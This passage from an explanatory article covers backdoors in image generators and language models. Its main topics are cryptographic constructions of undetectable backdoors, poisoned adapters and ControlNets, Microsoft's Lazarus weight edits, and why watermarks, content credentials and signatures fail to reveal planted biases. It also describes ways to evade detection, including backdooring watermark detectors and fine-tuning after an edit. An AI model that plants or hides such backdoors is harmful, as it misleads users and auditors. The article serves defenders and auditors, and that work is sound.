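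Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, the technique that lets a computer verify who issued a piece of software. The company adds a hidden check to the classifier, which tests whether certain small details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, the classifier changes its answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Let $h$ be the clean classifier and $\hat{h}$ the tampered one. For every efficient test $T$ that can only submit inputs and see the answers,

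$$\left| \Pr[T(h) = \text{alarm}] - \Pr[T(\hat{h}) = \text{alarm}] \right| \approx 0$$

Such a test can't find an input on which the two classifiers disagree, because finding one would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The proof doesn't cover a defender who can read the weights and might notice the added check.

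The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models, which pass the input through a layer of random features and train only what comes after it. The company trains honestly but draws the random features from a slightly different distribution that depends on its key. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard because of its links to lattice problems. The paper gives a similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights, based on a different hardness assumption.

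Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a network can be built so that its backdoor survives further training by gradient descent, the standard training method. Their result is a theoretical counterpart to the backdoors that outlast retraining. They suggest neutralising backdoors without detecting them, for example by adding random noise to every input, which resembles the rewording defence for prompts. The noise has to be strong enough to mask the attacker's change, so the defender needs a rough idea of how large that change could be.

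None of these theorems is about diffusion models, but the signature idea could probably be carried over to an image generator, since a program that reads a prompt can also check it for a signature. The trigger would then be a string that only the attacker could produce. This would work for someone who wanted to control particular pictures, but not for an advertiser or propagandist trying to reach ordinary users, who would never type the signature.

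A backdoor meant to reach ordinary users has to respond to words they use, or to no trigger at all. The theorem for black-box tests then no longer rules out detection, because a defender with a clean reference model can measure how often the payload appears in normal use.

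## What watermarks and content credentials prove

Most people who see a generated picture can't access the model that made it, so they can't measure how often a payload appears. They can check the picture for a provenance mark, which is a watermark or signed record that shows where the picture came from. The EU and California now require companies to add such marks to AI images. A valid mark is good evidence that a particular service made the picture, but people can't use it to tell whether the model has a backdoor, because the service adds the same marks either way.

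### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records that accompany an image file and follow a standard from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes each record as a series of statements, called assertions, which can cover how the file was created, how it was later edited and which device captured it.

Suppose an image service draws a president writing a letter. Its software collects the assertions $A$ and computes a hash $h(x)$ of the picture $x$, which is a short string of characters that would be different if the picture changed at all. It then signs both with the company's secret key:

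$$s = \text{Sign}_{\text{secret key}}(A,\, h(x))$$

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature $s$ against the assertions and the picture. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed these assertions about this picture, and nobody has changed either since. A certificate links the public key to the company's name.

C2PA requires every standard record to show whether the software created a new file, including by generating it with an AI model, or opened an existing file for editing. For new content, the record must also give the type of source. According to the Docs.rs documentation for *c2pa 0.79.4*, a C2PA software package, the type must come from a published list.

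The tool that made the record adds the main signature on behalf of whoever holds the signing key. A photographer or newspaper can add their own signature, which the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* treats as evidence independent of the tool's signature. A newspaper's signature on the president picture would show that the newspaper endorsed it, but the editors might still not know that the model favours red ties.

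The compulsory statements don't identify the model's weights. A record can name the model and its version, but the supplier writes these labels, and a tampered copy can have the same name and version as the original. Since C2PA allows other organisations to define their own assertions, a supplier could add a hash of the weights file, but a viewer would have to trust that the supplier hashed the file that generated the image. Even a correct hash would show only which file the supplier used, and the publisher's original may contain a backdoor.

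The record is also easy to lose because it isn't part of the picture. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and a website may strip it from uploaded files, so suppliers often add a watermark as well.

### Three kinds of watermark

A watermark is a faint signal in the image itself. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI, Stability AI and Google among the companies already watermarking generated images. It sorts the methods by whether the supplier adds the mark before, during or after generation.

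A mark added after generation is usually a string of bits, for example 48 zeros and ones. One program changes the finished picture slightly to encode the string, and a second program extracts a string from any picture. In many recent methods, both programs are neural networks. To check a picture, the supplier compares the extracted string with its own.

Cropping or compressing the picture can corrupt a few bits, so the supplier has to accept an imperfect match. In an unmarked picture, each bit should match by chance half the time. If the supplier accepts 41 or more matching bits out of 48, the chance of a false alarm is

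$$\sum_{i=41}^{48} \binom{48}{i} \frac{1}{2^{48}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in 3 million, provided the bits behave like independent coin tosses. Screening a billion unmarked photographs would still produce about 300 false alarms.

Stable Signature, a method from Meta, builds the watermark into the model's decoder. The supplier chooses a string and fine-tunes the decoder until an already trained watermark reader finds that string in every picture the decoder produces. The model then needs no separate marking step, and the supplier reads the mark the same way as one added after generation. A supplier could also give each customer's copy of the model a different string to identify which copy produced a picture.

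The third kind of mark is in the starting noise. *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes how two such methods work. In Tree-Ring, the program samples random noise as usual and converts it into frequencies with a Fourier transform. It writes a pattern of concentric rings into some of these frequencies and converts the result back into noise, from which the model generates the image.

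To read the mark, a checker has to run image generation in reverse, which doesn't require the prompt. The image encoder compresses the picture into a latent. The denoiser then estimates the noise to put back at each step, until the checker has approximately the noise the picture started from. The checker applies the Fourier transform to this noise and measures how far its frequencies are from the stored ring pattern. If the distance is below a threshold, the picture counts as marked.

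Gaussian Shading, the other method, can carry a message, such as an identification number. The program repeats each bit of the message many times and encrypts the result so that it looks random. Each encrypted bit sets the sign of one number in the starting noise, negative for 0 and positive for 1. The sizes of the numbers stay random, so the noise has the same distribution as ordinary noise. The checker recovers the noise as in Tree-Ring, turns the signs back into bits, decrypts them and takes a majority vote among the copies of each message bit.

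The repetition makes up for errors in recovering the noise. In the early Stable Diffusion models, a latent of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each contains 16,384 numbers, which is enough for 64 copies of a 256-bit message. Suppose the checker gets 30 percent of the signs wrong, independently of one another. The chance that at least half the copies of a given bit are wrong is

$$\sum_{i=32}^{64} \binom{64}{i}\, 0.3^i \times 0.7^{64-i} \approx 0.0006$$

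so the vote would get fewer than one bit in 1,000 wrong.

### A valid mark on a tampered model's picture

Suppose a company runs the copy of Stable Diffusion XL that Naseh and colleagues tampered with, and adds a signed record and a watermark to every picture. A user asks for a president writing a letter and gets a bald man in a red tie. According to the record, the company's AI system generated the picture that morning, which is true. The signature is valid, and the watermark reader finds the right string.

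The backdoor doesn't interfere with any of the three watermarks. A program that marks finished pictures will mark a picture from the backdoored model like any other. Stable Signature adds its mark in the decoder, so a backdoor in the denoiser doesn't affect it. The third watermark is in the starting noise. The backdoor changes how the model turns that noise into a picture, but a checker using the same model should still be able to recover the noise.

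In terms of Bayes' rule, a valid mark changes the odds of tampering by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{valid mark} \mid \text{tampered})}{P(\text{valid mark} \mid \text{clean})} \approx 1$$

so it leaves them where they were. Even a single picture of a bald president in a red tie is better evidence than that.

Knowing which company made a picture can still be a reason to trust it, because a large developer has more to lose from a scandal than an anonymous uploader does. But that reason depends on what the viewer knows about the company, and the company may not know its model has a backdoor. If its staff unknowingly fine-tuned the model on a poisoned dataset, they would sign every biased picture in good faith.

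The signature on a content credential protects it from later changes, but the credential lists nothing about the model's behaviour that anyone could test. Public descriptions of watermarks and credentials can give the wrong impression. KALW's *Landmark AI transparency law takes effect in California* (2026) quotes Eddan Katz of Encypher, a company that verifies AI content, who compares the embedded data to a "tamper-proof nutrition label". A food label, however, is useful because someone can test the food against it.

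A missing mark is also weak evidence of a picture's origin. The picture may be a photograph, it may come from a model that adds no marks, or its mark may have been lost after it was generated.

### Tracing a bias to its source

Provenance marks become more useful once an investigator suspects a particular bias, because they make it possible to sort images by the model that generated them.

Suppose the investigator searches the web and collects 1,200 generated pictures of presidents writing, 12 from each of 100 services. One service has the president backdoor, with a bias rate of 64.6 percent, and the others have the clean base rate of 12.0 percent. Without marks, the investigator can only count the whole collection. About 150 pictures will show a bald man in a red tie, compared with 144 if every service were clean. Chance alone often moves that count by 11 or more, so the investigator would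 not notice the difference.

With marks, the investigator can count each service's pictures separately. The tampered service should have about eight such pictures out of 12, while a clean one should have one or two. As in the earlier test of 12 images, flagging any service with five or more would very probably catch the tampered one. It would also flag about one of the 99 clean services by chance, so the investigator should generate a new batch from each flagged service before accusing anyone.

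A new batch would also avoid two other problems with posted images. People don't post a random sample of what they generate, and the marks don't have to include the prompt, so we can't rule out that some users asked for the red tie. Somebody might also have copied a service's watermark onto pictures from elsewhere.

If the marks include the time and the model version, the investigator can look for when the bias began. A jump from 12 to 65 percent after an update would suggest that something the company changed in it was the cause. A picture library could then search its archive for other pictures from the affected version.

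Marks could also help developers keep poisoned pictures out of training data. Naseh and colleagues made their poisoned pictures with Midjourney, so a developer who excluded all pictures with AI marks would remove any that still had one. The same filter would slow the spread of logos from one generation of models to the next. But an attacker can use a generator that adds no marks, and many developers deliberately train on generated pictures, such as the Midjourney set used in the Silent Branding experiments.

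### Trusting the supplier

What watermarks and content credentials prove depends on the supplier adding the marks and reading them honestly. Users can't skip the marking step if the company keeps its model on its own servers. But if it publishes the weights, whoever runs the model also controls the software around it, and can leave out a program that marks finished pictures or start from ordinary noise instead of marked noise.

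Stable Signature was meant to solve this problem by building the mark into the model's weights. Hu and colleagues showed that someone with those weights can remove the mark while keeping the pictures' quality. Signed records have a similar weakness when the software runs on a user's own computer, because it signs pictures with a secret key that a determined user may be able to extract.

The strength of this evidence also depends on the tool used to check it. Checking a signed record takes only a public key and standard cryptographic software, which anyone can inspect. Watermark detection often relies on a neural network, and outsiders can't easily tell what else that network has learned. Detecting a mark in the starting noise requires the model's image encoder and denoiser, which normally come from the supplier under investigation. Liu and colleagues showed that a supplier can plant a backdoor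 in the detection network that lets selected pictures pass as unmarked while the detector works normally on the rest.

A regulator that relies on such a detector therefore has to audit the detector as well as the image model. Tracing works best when an honest supplier is the victim of a poisoned dataset or a dishonest employee, and worst when the supplier planted the backdoor itself. Such a supplier has a motive to make its pictures hard to trace and may also control the tracing tool.

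### Marking laws in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated. A provider is broadly a company that offers an AI system under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

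California's AI Transparency Act also requires a hidden mark in generated images. An amendment, SB 1000, removed the law's threshold of a million monthly users, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. Companies that break it face fines of $5,000 per violation per day. Only state authorities can enforce it, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), so a user who received unmarked pictures couldn't sue under it.

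The main duties in both places are already in force:

| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking duty begins for new systems | Marking duty begins for systems with over a million monthly users |
| 30 September 2026 | | Marking duty extends to smaller systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking duty begins for systems that were on the market before August | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Duties begin for large online platforms and sites that host models |
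| 2 February 2027 | Deadline for signatories of the EU code to make their watermark detectors work together | |

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary set of measures that providers can follow to show that they comply with Article 50. It calls for two layers of marking on images, a signed record and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that only C2PA currently meets the description of the signed record. Under the code, the marks must survive ordinary changes such as cropping, compression and screenshots, as far as technically feasible. Providers must also offer a detection tool that is free for most users.

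By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the code. The European Commission (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, as signatories of the part on marking.

California's law is more useful than the EU code for tracing a bias. It requires the mark to give the provider, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier for the picture, either directly or through a link. The EU code requires signatories to record only that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage them to add the names of the company and the system, and leave the model's identifier and version number optional. Neither the law nor the code requires a hash of the weights, so if a company swapped in a tampered copy without changing the version number, the marks would not show it.

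### Whether the laws cover tampered models

Neither law's marking rules require anyone to check a model for backdoors or disclose a planted bias. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the marking duty concerns how content was made and its artificial origin. A company that runs a model with the president backdoor would comply with that duty if it marked every picture correctly.

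Under the EU rules, a company that fine-tunes an existing image generator and offers it under its own name becomes a provider and has to mark the output. If the company unknowingly used the Silent Branding dataset for fine-tuning, it would have to mark the pictures as AI-generated, but the marking rule would not require it to look for the logo.

People who publish only a model often fall outside Article 50, because the duty applies to complete AI systems. An open-source image generator that people can use directly counts as a system. A weights file or an adapter on a sharing site probably doesn't, though the Commission encourages its publisher to support marking. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the December 2025 draft of the code suggested encoding marks in the weights of open models. The final code only encourages model providers to build in watermarks. Signatories who release open-source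 models must tell users in the documentation not to remove the marks in signed records, but they don't have to forbid it in the licence.

Other laws may apply to the tampering itself. The European Commission notes that a system that complies with Article 50 can still be unlawful in other respects, and that EU consumer law prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. This prohibition might apply to a service that concealed an advertising deal, as in the fast-food scenario that Vice and colleagues studied. It would be harder to apply to an anonymous uploader who sells nothing.

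California's rules for sites that host models come closest to regulating the distribution of tampered copies. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the 2025 amendment bars these sites from knowingly offering a generative AI system that doesn't add the required marks, starting in January 2027. A site could therefore have to remove a clean image generator that adds no marks but could keep offering a backdoored one that marks its images correctly.

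## Deciding whether to trust a downloaded model

The marking laws don't require anyone to check a model for backdoors, so that job falls to the people who download it. They can scan the file, verify who signed it, test the model and compare it with the original. These checks cover different things, and a model can pass most of them and still contain a planted bias.

### How an image model reaches its users

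A hobbyist's image generator is often a collection of files from several people. The base weights come from a developer such as Black Forest Labs. Someone else may have fine-tuned them for photographs or cartoons, and the user then adds adapters for a particular face or style. The text encoder and control module are often separate files too. A control module, such as a ControlNet, lets the user guide the composition with an outline or a depth map. If one file in 1,000 had a backdoor, a set-up of five unrelated files would have about a 1 in 200 chance of containing at least one.

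Most of these files come from sharing sites. Hugging Face (2026), which hosts AI models of every kind, reported 13 million users in 2025. By August 2026 it had 2.96 million public models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Civitai specialises in image models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 items published there up to January 2025, of which 94 percent were adapters and 4 percent complete models. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a figure of 868,069 adapters trained on Civitai each month.

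On Hugging Face, 85.6 percent of models have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for about half of all downloads. An attacker's model would therefore probably get few downloads, but a popular one could reach a great many people. Attackers also don't need a company's name to attract downloads, since independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

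Users typically choose an adapter by its preview pictures, title and ratings, according to *Customization under Fire*. A prompt-aligned backdoor would hardly affect any of these. The previews would look right, and people who got the picture they asked for would have no reason to leave a bad rating.

Copies make a file's origin harder to trace. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied image models that people openly advertise for uses the hosting sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. They found 23,947 such models on eight sites, counting versions and copies separately. About 41 percent had copies on other sites, and 12 percent were still available through an archive after the original site had banned them. Deleting a backdoored model from one site would likewise leave any copies elsewhere available.

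Some people use these models without downloading anything. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 software projects on GitHub that included one of the models, and two companies that offered 3,930 of the models as online services. Customers of these services rely on whatever checks the operator made.

### Four entry points

A backdoor can enter at four points along this route, and different people are in a position to notice it.

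| Who plants it | How it gets in | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| An insider | Changes the data or weights before release | Colleagues with earlier copies and training logs |
| The provider | Trains the bias in deliberately | Staff who know about it, or auditors who measure the pictures |
| An uploader | Alters a public model and shares the result | Anyone who compares it with the original |
| Someone who posts poisoned pictures online | The developer's web crawler collects them | The developer, by looking for patterns across the training set |

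The uploader is the easiest to catch because the clean original is usually public, so the download can be compared with it. In the other three cases, the official file contains the backdoor, so a download that matches it exactly contains the backdoor too. An outsider can also gain an insider's access by breaking into an employee's account or the company's storage, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* points out.

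If a model was trained on poisoned pictures from the web, there may be no clean version of it. To make one, the developer would have to find the poisoned pictures and retrain the model without them.

### When an add-on carries the fault

Checking the base model isn't enough if the user then attaches another component to it. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) planted a backdoor in ControlNets for two versions of Stable Diffusion without changing the base models. The trigger was their company's logo in the corner of the picture that guides the composition. When the logo was present, the ControlNet overrode the prompt and produced a pornographic image.

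When ten of the 1,000 pictures used to train each ControlNet were poisoned, the attack succeeded 90 to 91 percent of the time on pictures of everyday objects, and 64 or 98 percent of the time on faces, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. Across all tests, the success rate ranged from 64 to 100 percent. Poisoning more pictures didn't always raise the rate, perhaps because each rate was measured on only 100 test pictures.

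The payload does not match the prompt, and an ordinary safety filter has a good chance of catching it. The result still matters for subtler payloads, because a backdoored ControlNet can produce the attacker's pictures even if the user has confirmed that every weight in the base model is genuine. Testing with text prompts alone would also miss the backdoor, since the trigger is in the guiding picture. Lapid and Dubin counted over 1,100 ControlNets on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one with little or no verification.

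### Scans, hashes and signatures

Older model files often use pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a file is loaded. A malware scanner looks for dangerous commands before the user loads the file. Files in the newer safetensors format contain only arrays of numbers and a text header, so a program can load them without running any commands from the file.

A clean scan or a safetensors file is therefore good evidence that the file won't take over the user's computer, but it isn't evidence about what the model has learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code from a backdoor in the weights, which runs no malicious code. The red tie is stored in the same arrays of numbers as everything else the model can draw. A backdoor can also be in the program code supplied with a model, so someone has to review that code as well as the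 weights. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) showed this for models including image generators in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*.

A user can compute a download's hash and compare it with the one the publisher lists, but a match shows only that the two files are the same. Someone who broke into the publisher's page could replace both the file and the hash. Model signing deals with this by having the publisher sign the hash, much as image services sign content credentials. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the publisher signed it.

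A signature check does not cover anything that happened before the model was signed. A model can have a valid signature even if an insider edited it, the provider altered it for an advertising deal, or its training set was poisoned. Someone who uploads a tampered model can also honestly sign it as their own work. Signing is still useful because it reduces the number of people the user has to trust. Microsoft is developing cryptographic signatures for models, along with checks on their origin, according to iXBT's *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026).

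Hashes also help after someone finds a backdoor, because anyone who has the same file can recognise it, whichever site it came from. They don't help with a compressed or converted copy, since even a tiny change to the file gives a different hash.

### Training records and test pictures

A record of the training data could reveal poisoning that a signature can't, but most adapters lack a good record. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) found detailed training information for fewer than a quarter of the adapters it examined. This information is usually a list of settings and caption words that the training software writes and an uploader could edit. Captions alone would reveal little about the word-pair attack, so an auditor also needs the pictures.

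Behavioural tests examine the model's output directly. They can show how often an attribute appears for the prompts tried, but they can't cover every prompt. The effort they take depends mainly on how much the tester already suspects. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that many adapters on Civitai have legitimate trigger words that aren't English words, so an odd trigger word there is no reason for suspicion. A tester who tried only dictionary words would miss a backdoor tied to such a word.

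A test can also miss a backdoor if it is run too early. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a backdoor for image classifiers that stays inactive until the user adapts the model in a particular way. In one test before adaptation, the trigger worked 0.1 percent of the time, no more than on a clean model. After adaptation, it worked about 99 percent of the time on standard image tests. Two of the six defences tried against it passed every poisoned model as clean. The attack depends on the user following the supplier's instructions for adapting the model, and it hasn't been demonstrated on image generators, but it is a good reason to test the finished set-up, with every adapter and control module attached, instead of only the parts.

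### Comparing the weights

In November 2026, Microsoft published research on how well AI agents can find tampering by reading a model's weights. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed that changing fewer than ten neurons, a method they call Lazarus, can make a language model issue an attacker's command when a trigger appears. The edited models behaved almost normally on ordinary tasks.

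They then gave AI agents one model at a time, without the original, and asked whether someone had tampered with it. There were 114 edited models and 103 unedited ones. The agents could also answer that they couldn't tell.

| Auditor | Edited models judged tampered | Edited models judged clean | Unedited models judged tampered | Unedited models judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
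| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

An accusation from either agent is strong evidence, although the false-alarm rates come from only one and two mistakes. Reassurance is worth much less. Astra never judged a model clean, so it can't clear one. When Opus judges a model clean, the odds of tampering change by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{judged clean} \mid \text{edited})}{P(\text{judged clean} \mid \text{unedited})} = \frac{41.2}{93.2} \approx 0.44$$

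If one model in 1,000 had such an edit, a clean verdict would reduce the probability only to about 1 in 2,260.

Zeng and colleagues also built a simpler detector that looks for five unusual patterns in the last layer. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 2 to 26 percent. The edited models used to train the detector were made by the same method as those used to test it. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, raised a related objection in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He argued that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch edits an attacker had designed to evade it.

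Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its unmodified original. Microsoft's reasoning is that honest fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while an implanted edit changes a few by a lot. Let $\Delta w_n$ be the change in the weights of neuron $n$. One way to measure how concentrated the changes are is

$$C = \frac{\sum_{n \in \text{7 largest}} \lVert \Delta w_n \rVert^2}{\sum_{\text{all } n} \lVert \Delta w_n \rVert^2}$$

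In one of the Lazarus models, the researchers edited seven of about 12,000 neurons in the last layer and nothing else, so $C$ would be 1. If fine-tuning had changed all 12,000 equally, $C$ would be about 0.0006. Real fine-tuning changes neurons less evenly, but the two cases should still be easy to tell apart. An attacker could try to make them harder to distinguish by fine-tuning the model after editing it.

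### What carries over to image models

Checking a downloaded model for a word-pair backdoor also requires an original to compare it with. As with the Lazarus models, routine quality tests barely distinguish a model with this backdoor from a clean one.

The pattern of a few large changes carries over only to backdoors made by editing weights directly, and nobody seems to have tested Microsoft's detector on an image generator even for those. Naseh's group and Jang's group planted their biases by fine-tuning on doctored pictures. The changes are probably spread across the network much like those from harmless fine-tuning, so a comparison would only confirm the uploader's statement that the model had been changed.

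The Lazarus findings may apply most directly to prompt rewriters, since these are language models that produce text. The Hacker News describes an earlier Microsoft scanner that also works only on language models, and works best when the backdoor always gives the same output. The scanner is therefore poorly suited to detecting a bias that only makes red ties more common.

Comparing a download with the original is still useful for image models if the user checks one component at a time. If an uploader says they trained only the denoiser, the text encoder and decoder should match the publisher's files exactly, and any difference is a reason to reject the download. The user can also replace both components with the originals, which removes anything hidden in them.

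Adapters are easier to check than full models. An adapter's file contains only the correction $BA$, which is everything the uploader changed, and switching the adapter off restores the base model. The user can therefore generate images from the same prompts and seeds with and without the adapter, and compare them. If the base model is clean, it serves as the reference model that an auditor otherwise struggles to find. The user still has to judge which differences are intended, because an adapter for 1950s office scenes, for example, is supposed to put more men in ties.

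*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) searches the adapter's weights for a trigger. It runs every token in the vocabulary through the adapter and measures how strongly the adapter responds, on the theory that a word repeated throughout the poisoned captions will stand out. This takes under four seconds per adapter and requires no images. On adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it detected 96.6 percent of 840 backdoored ones and flagged 11 percent of 840 popular public ones. It also detected 95.8 percent of the adapters in one group that used common words as triggers.

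The program would probably do worse on a logo that needs no trigger, because no word would stand out. If Civitai used it to scan 868,069 adapters a month, the same false-alarm rate would result in about 95,000 of them being wrongly flagged.

### Has anyone found one?

There appears to be no confirmed case of a prompt-aligned backdoor in a public image model. Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use Lazarus, and security researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems. The closest thing to a real case is a 2023 demonstration, mentioned by Zeng and colleagues, in which researchers edited a language model to repeat one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The model still performed normally on standard tests.

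Two studies found public adapters that may be worth checking for backdoors. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* searched the detailed training records of 13,224 adapters for methods that backdoor attacks also use. Only 22 combined a rare trigger word with extra training material that protects the model's other behaviour. Hobbyists do the same when they teach a model a new face, so this isn't evidence that any of the 22 has a backdoor. Liu and Zhang treated all 840 of their public adapters as clean, so if any of the 92 or so that their program flagged had a real backdoor, they would have counted it as a false alarm.

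The lack of cases would be more reassuring if more people had looked. Suppose researchers examined $n$ randomly chosen adapters with a detector that catches a share $s$ of backdoors, and found none. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than a share $q$ have one, they would need

$$n \approx \frac{3}{s\,q}$$

For $q$ = 1 in 1,000 and the detection rate Liu and Zhang measured, that is about 3,100 adapters. Roughly 340 of them would trigger false alarms that someone would have to investigate. A research group could manage this, but the answer would cover only the kinds of backdoor the program can detect.

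A backdoor might be hard to confirm even after a user notices its effects, because fine-tuned models also pick up recurring objects by accident. If an adapter kept adding a coffee chain's cup to its pictures, the chain might have paid the uploader, or the uploader might have taken all the training photographs in one of the chain's cafés.

### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can reasonably ask whether checking a downloaded model for backdoors is worth the time. Ordinary bias is certain to exist, affects every user and is often as large as any bias attackers have planted. Stable Diffusion drew mostly White men as financial managers with no attacker involved. Very few real prompts would activate the word-pair backdoors.

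People with bad intentions also have simpler options. A propagandist can generate pictures and post them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found over 34,000 models on Civitai for imitating celebrities, downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Advertisers can also work openly. Wang and colleagues describe a campaign that used deepfake and pornographic models to advertise a service for running social media accounts.

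A backdoor reaches people who chose the model for reasons unrelated to the attacker's aim, and they publish its pictures under their own names. By contrast, a model for making deepfakes attracts people who want deepfakes, and a propagandist's own posts come from an account that readers can learn to distrust. Poisoned pictures are cheap, so even a weak motive might be enough. The attacker may also care about a single victim, such as a rival's advertising agency, and then it doesn't matter how few people use the model.

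The sceptic is still right that ordinary bias is the higher priority for most users, because it is a known problem, while planted bias in public image models has so far been shown only in the laboratory. But users rarely have to choose between them, because counting what a model draws for their own prompts measures both at once. They can then decide whether the rate is acceptable without knowing its cause. Finding out who caused it matters more to the sharing site, which has to decide whether to ban the uploader.

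### Three users

Consider a newspaper that wants illustrations for its articles. It can afford to avoid uploaders entirely by taking the base model from its developer in safetensors format, checking the signature or hash, and training any house style on its own pictures. That leaves insiders, the developer and poisoned web data, for which it has no clean reference model. It can still measure what it would be publishing. For a margin of error of 10 percentage points, each subject needs

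$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.10^2} \approx 96$$

pictures. Fifty subjects that the paper often illustrates, such as doctors and politicians, would take about 5,000. At the two to three cents a picture that Naseh's group paid, this would cost $100 to $150, plus the time to check the results. The newspaper should keep the old version when it updates the model and run the same prompts on both, so that the old version can serve as the reference for whatever the update changed.

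Its editors can also write longer prompts. A prompt that gives the politician's age, clothes and surroundings leaves fewer details to the model and makes a wrong tie a visible mistake. The remaining risk is a bias in a subject nobody tested or a detail nobody specified. The editors would probably notice it only by looking back over a year of published illustrations.

An advertising agency has a harder problem because it needs many styles and may use adapters and ControlNets from strangers. The worst case is a competitor's logo or a hate symbol in a client's campaign. For each adapter, the agency could generate 300 pictures with the adapter on and 300 with it off, using prompts from its own work and the control pictures it expects to use. If the adapter put a logo in 1 percent of pictures, the logo would appear at least once in the 300 about 95 percent of the time. Comparing the two sets would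 also reveal shifts in age, gender or mood larger than about 8 percentage points, although the agency should expect about one false alarm if it checks 20 such attributes.

The agency should have people and software check the pictures in groups, since reviewers can miss a repeated logo when they see pictures one by one. It should also record the hash of every file it uses, so that it can find the affected campaigns if a problem emerges later. The remaining risks are a trigger word that first appears in next year's brief and a symbol that none of the reviewers recognises. For a large client, the agency may prefer to pay an artist for original training pictures and train its own adapter.

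A hobbyist can do the basic checks for free by choosing safetensors files, downloading the base model from its developer and ignoring adapters that come with unexplained code. They can also generate thirty pictures from varied prompts and view them side by side. If a logo appears in 10.5 percent of images, there is about a 96 percent chance that at least one of the thirty will contain it. If something keeps recurring, switching off the adapter will show whether it is the source. These checks won't find a rare trigger or a slight change in who appears as a doctor, but missing one matters little if the pictures are for the hobbyist's own wall. It matters more if the hobbyist merges the adapter into a full model and uploads the result, because the next user can't switch the adapter off.
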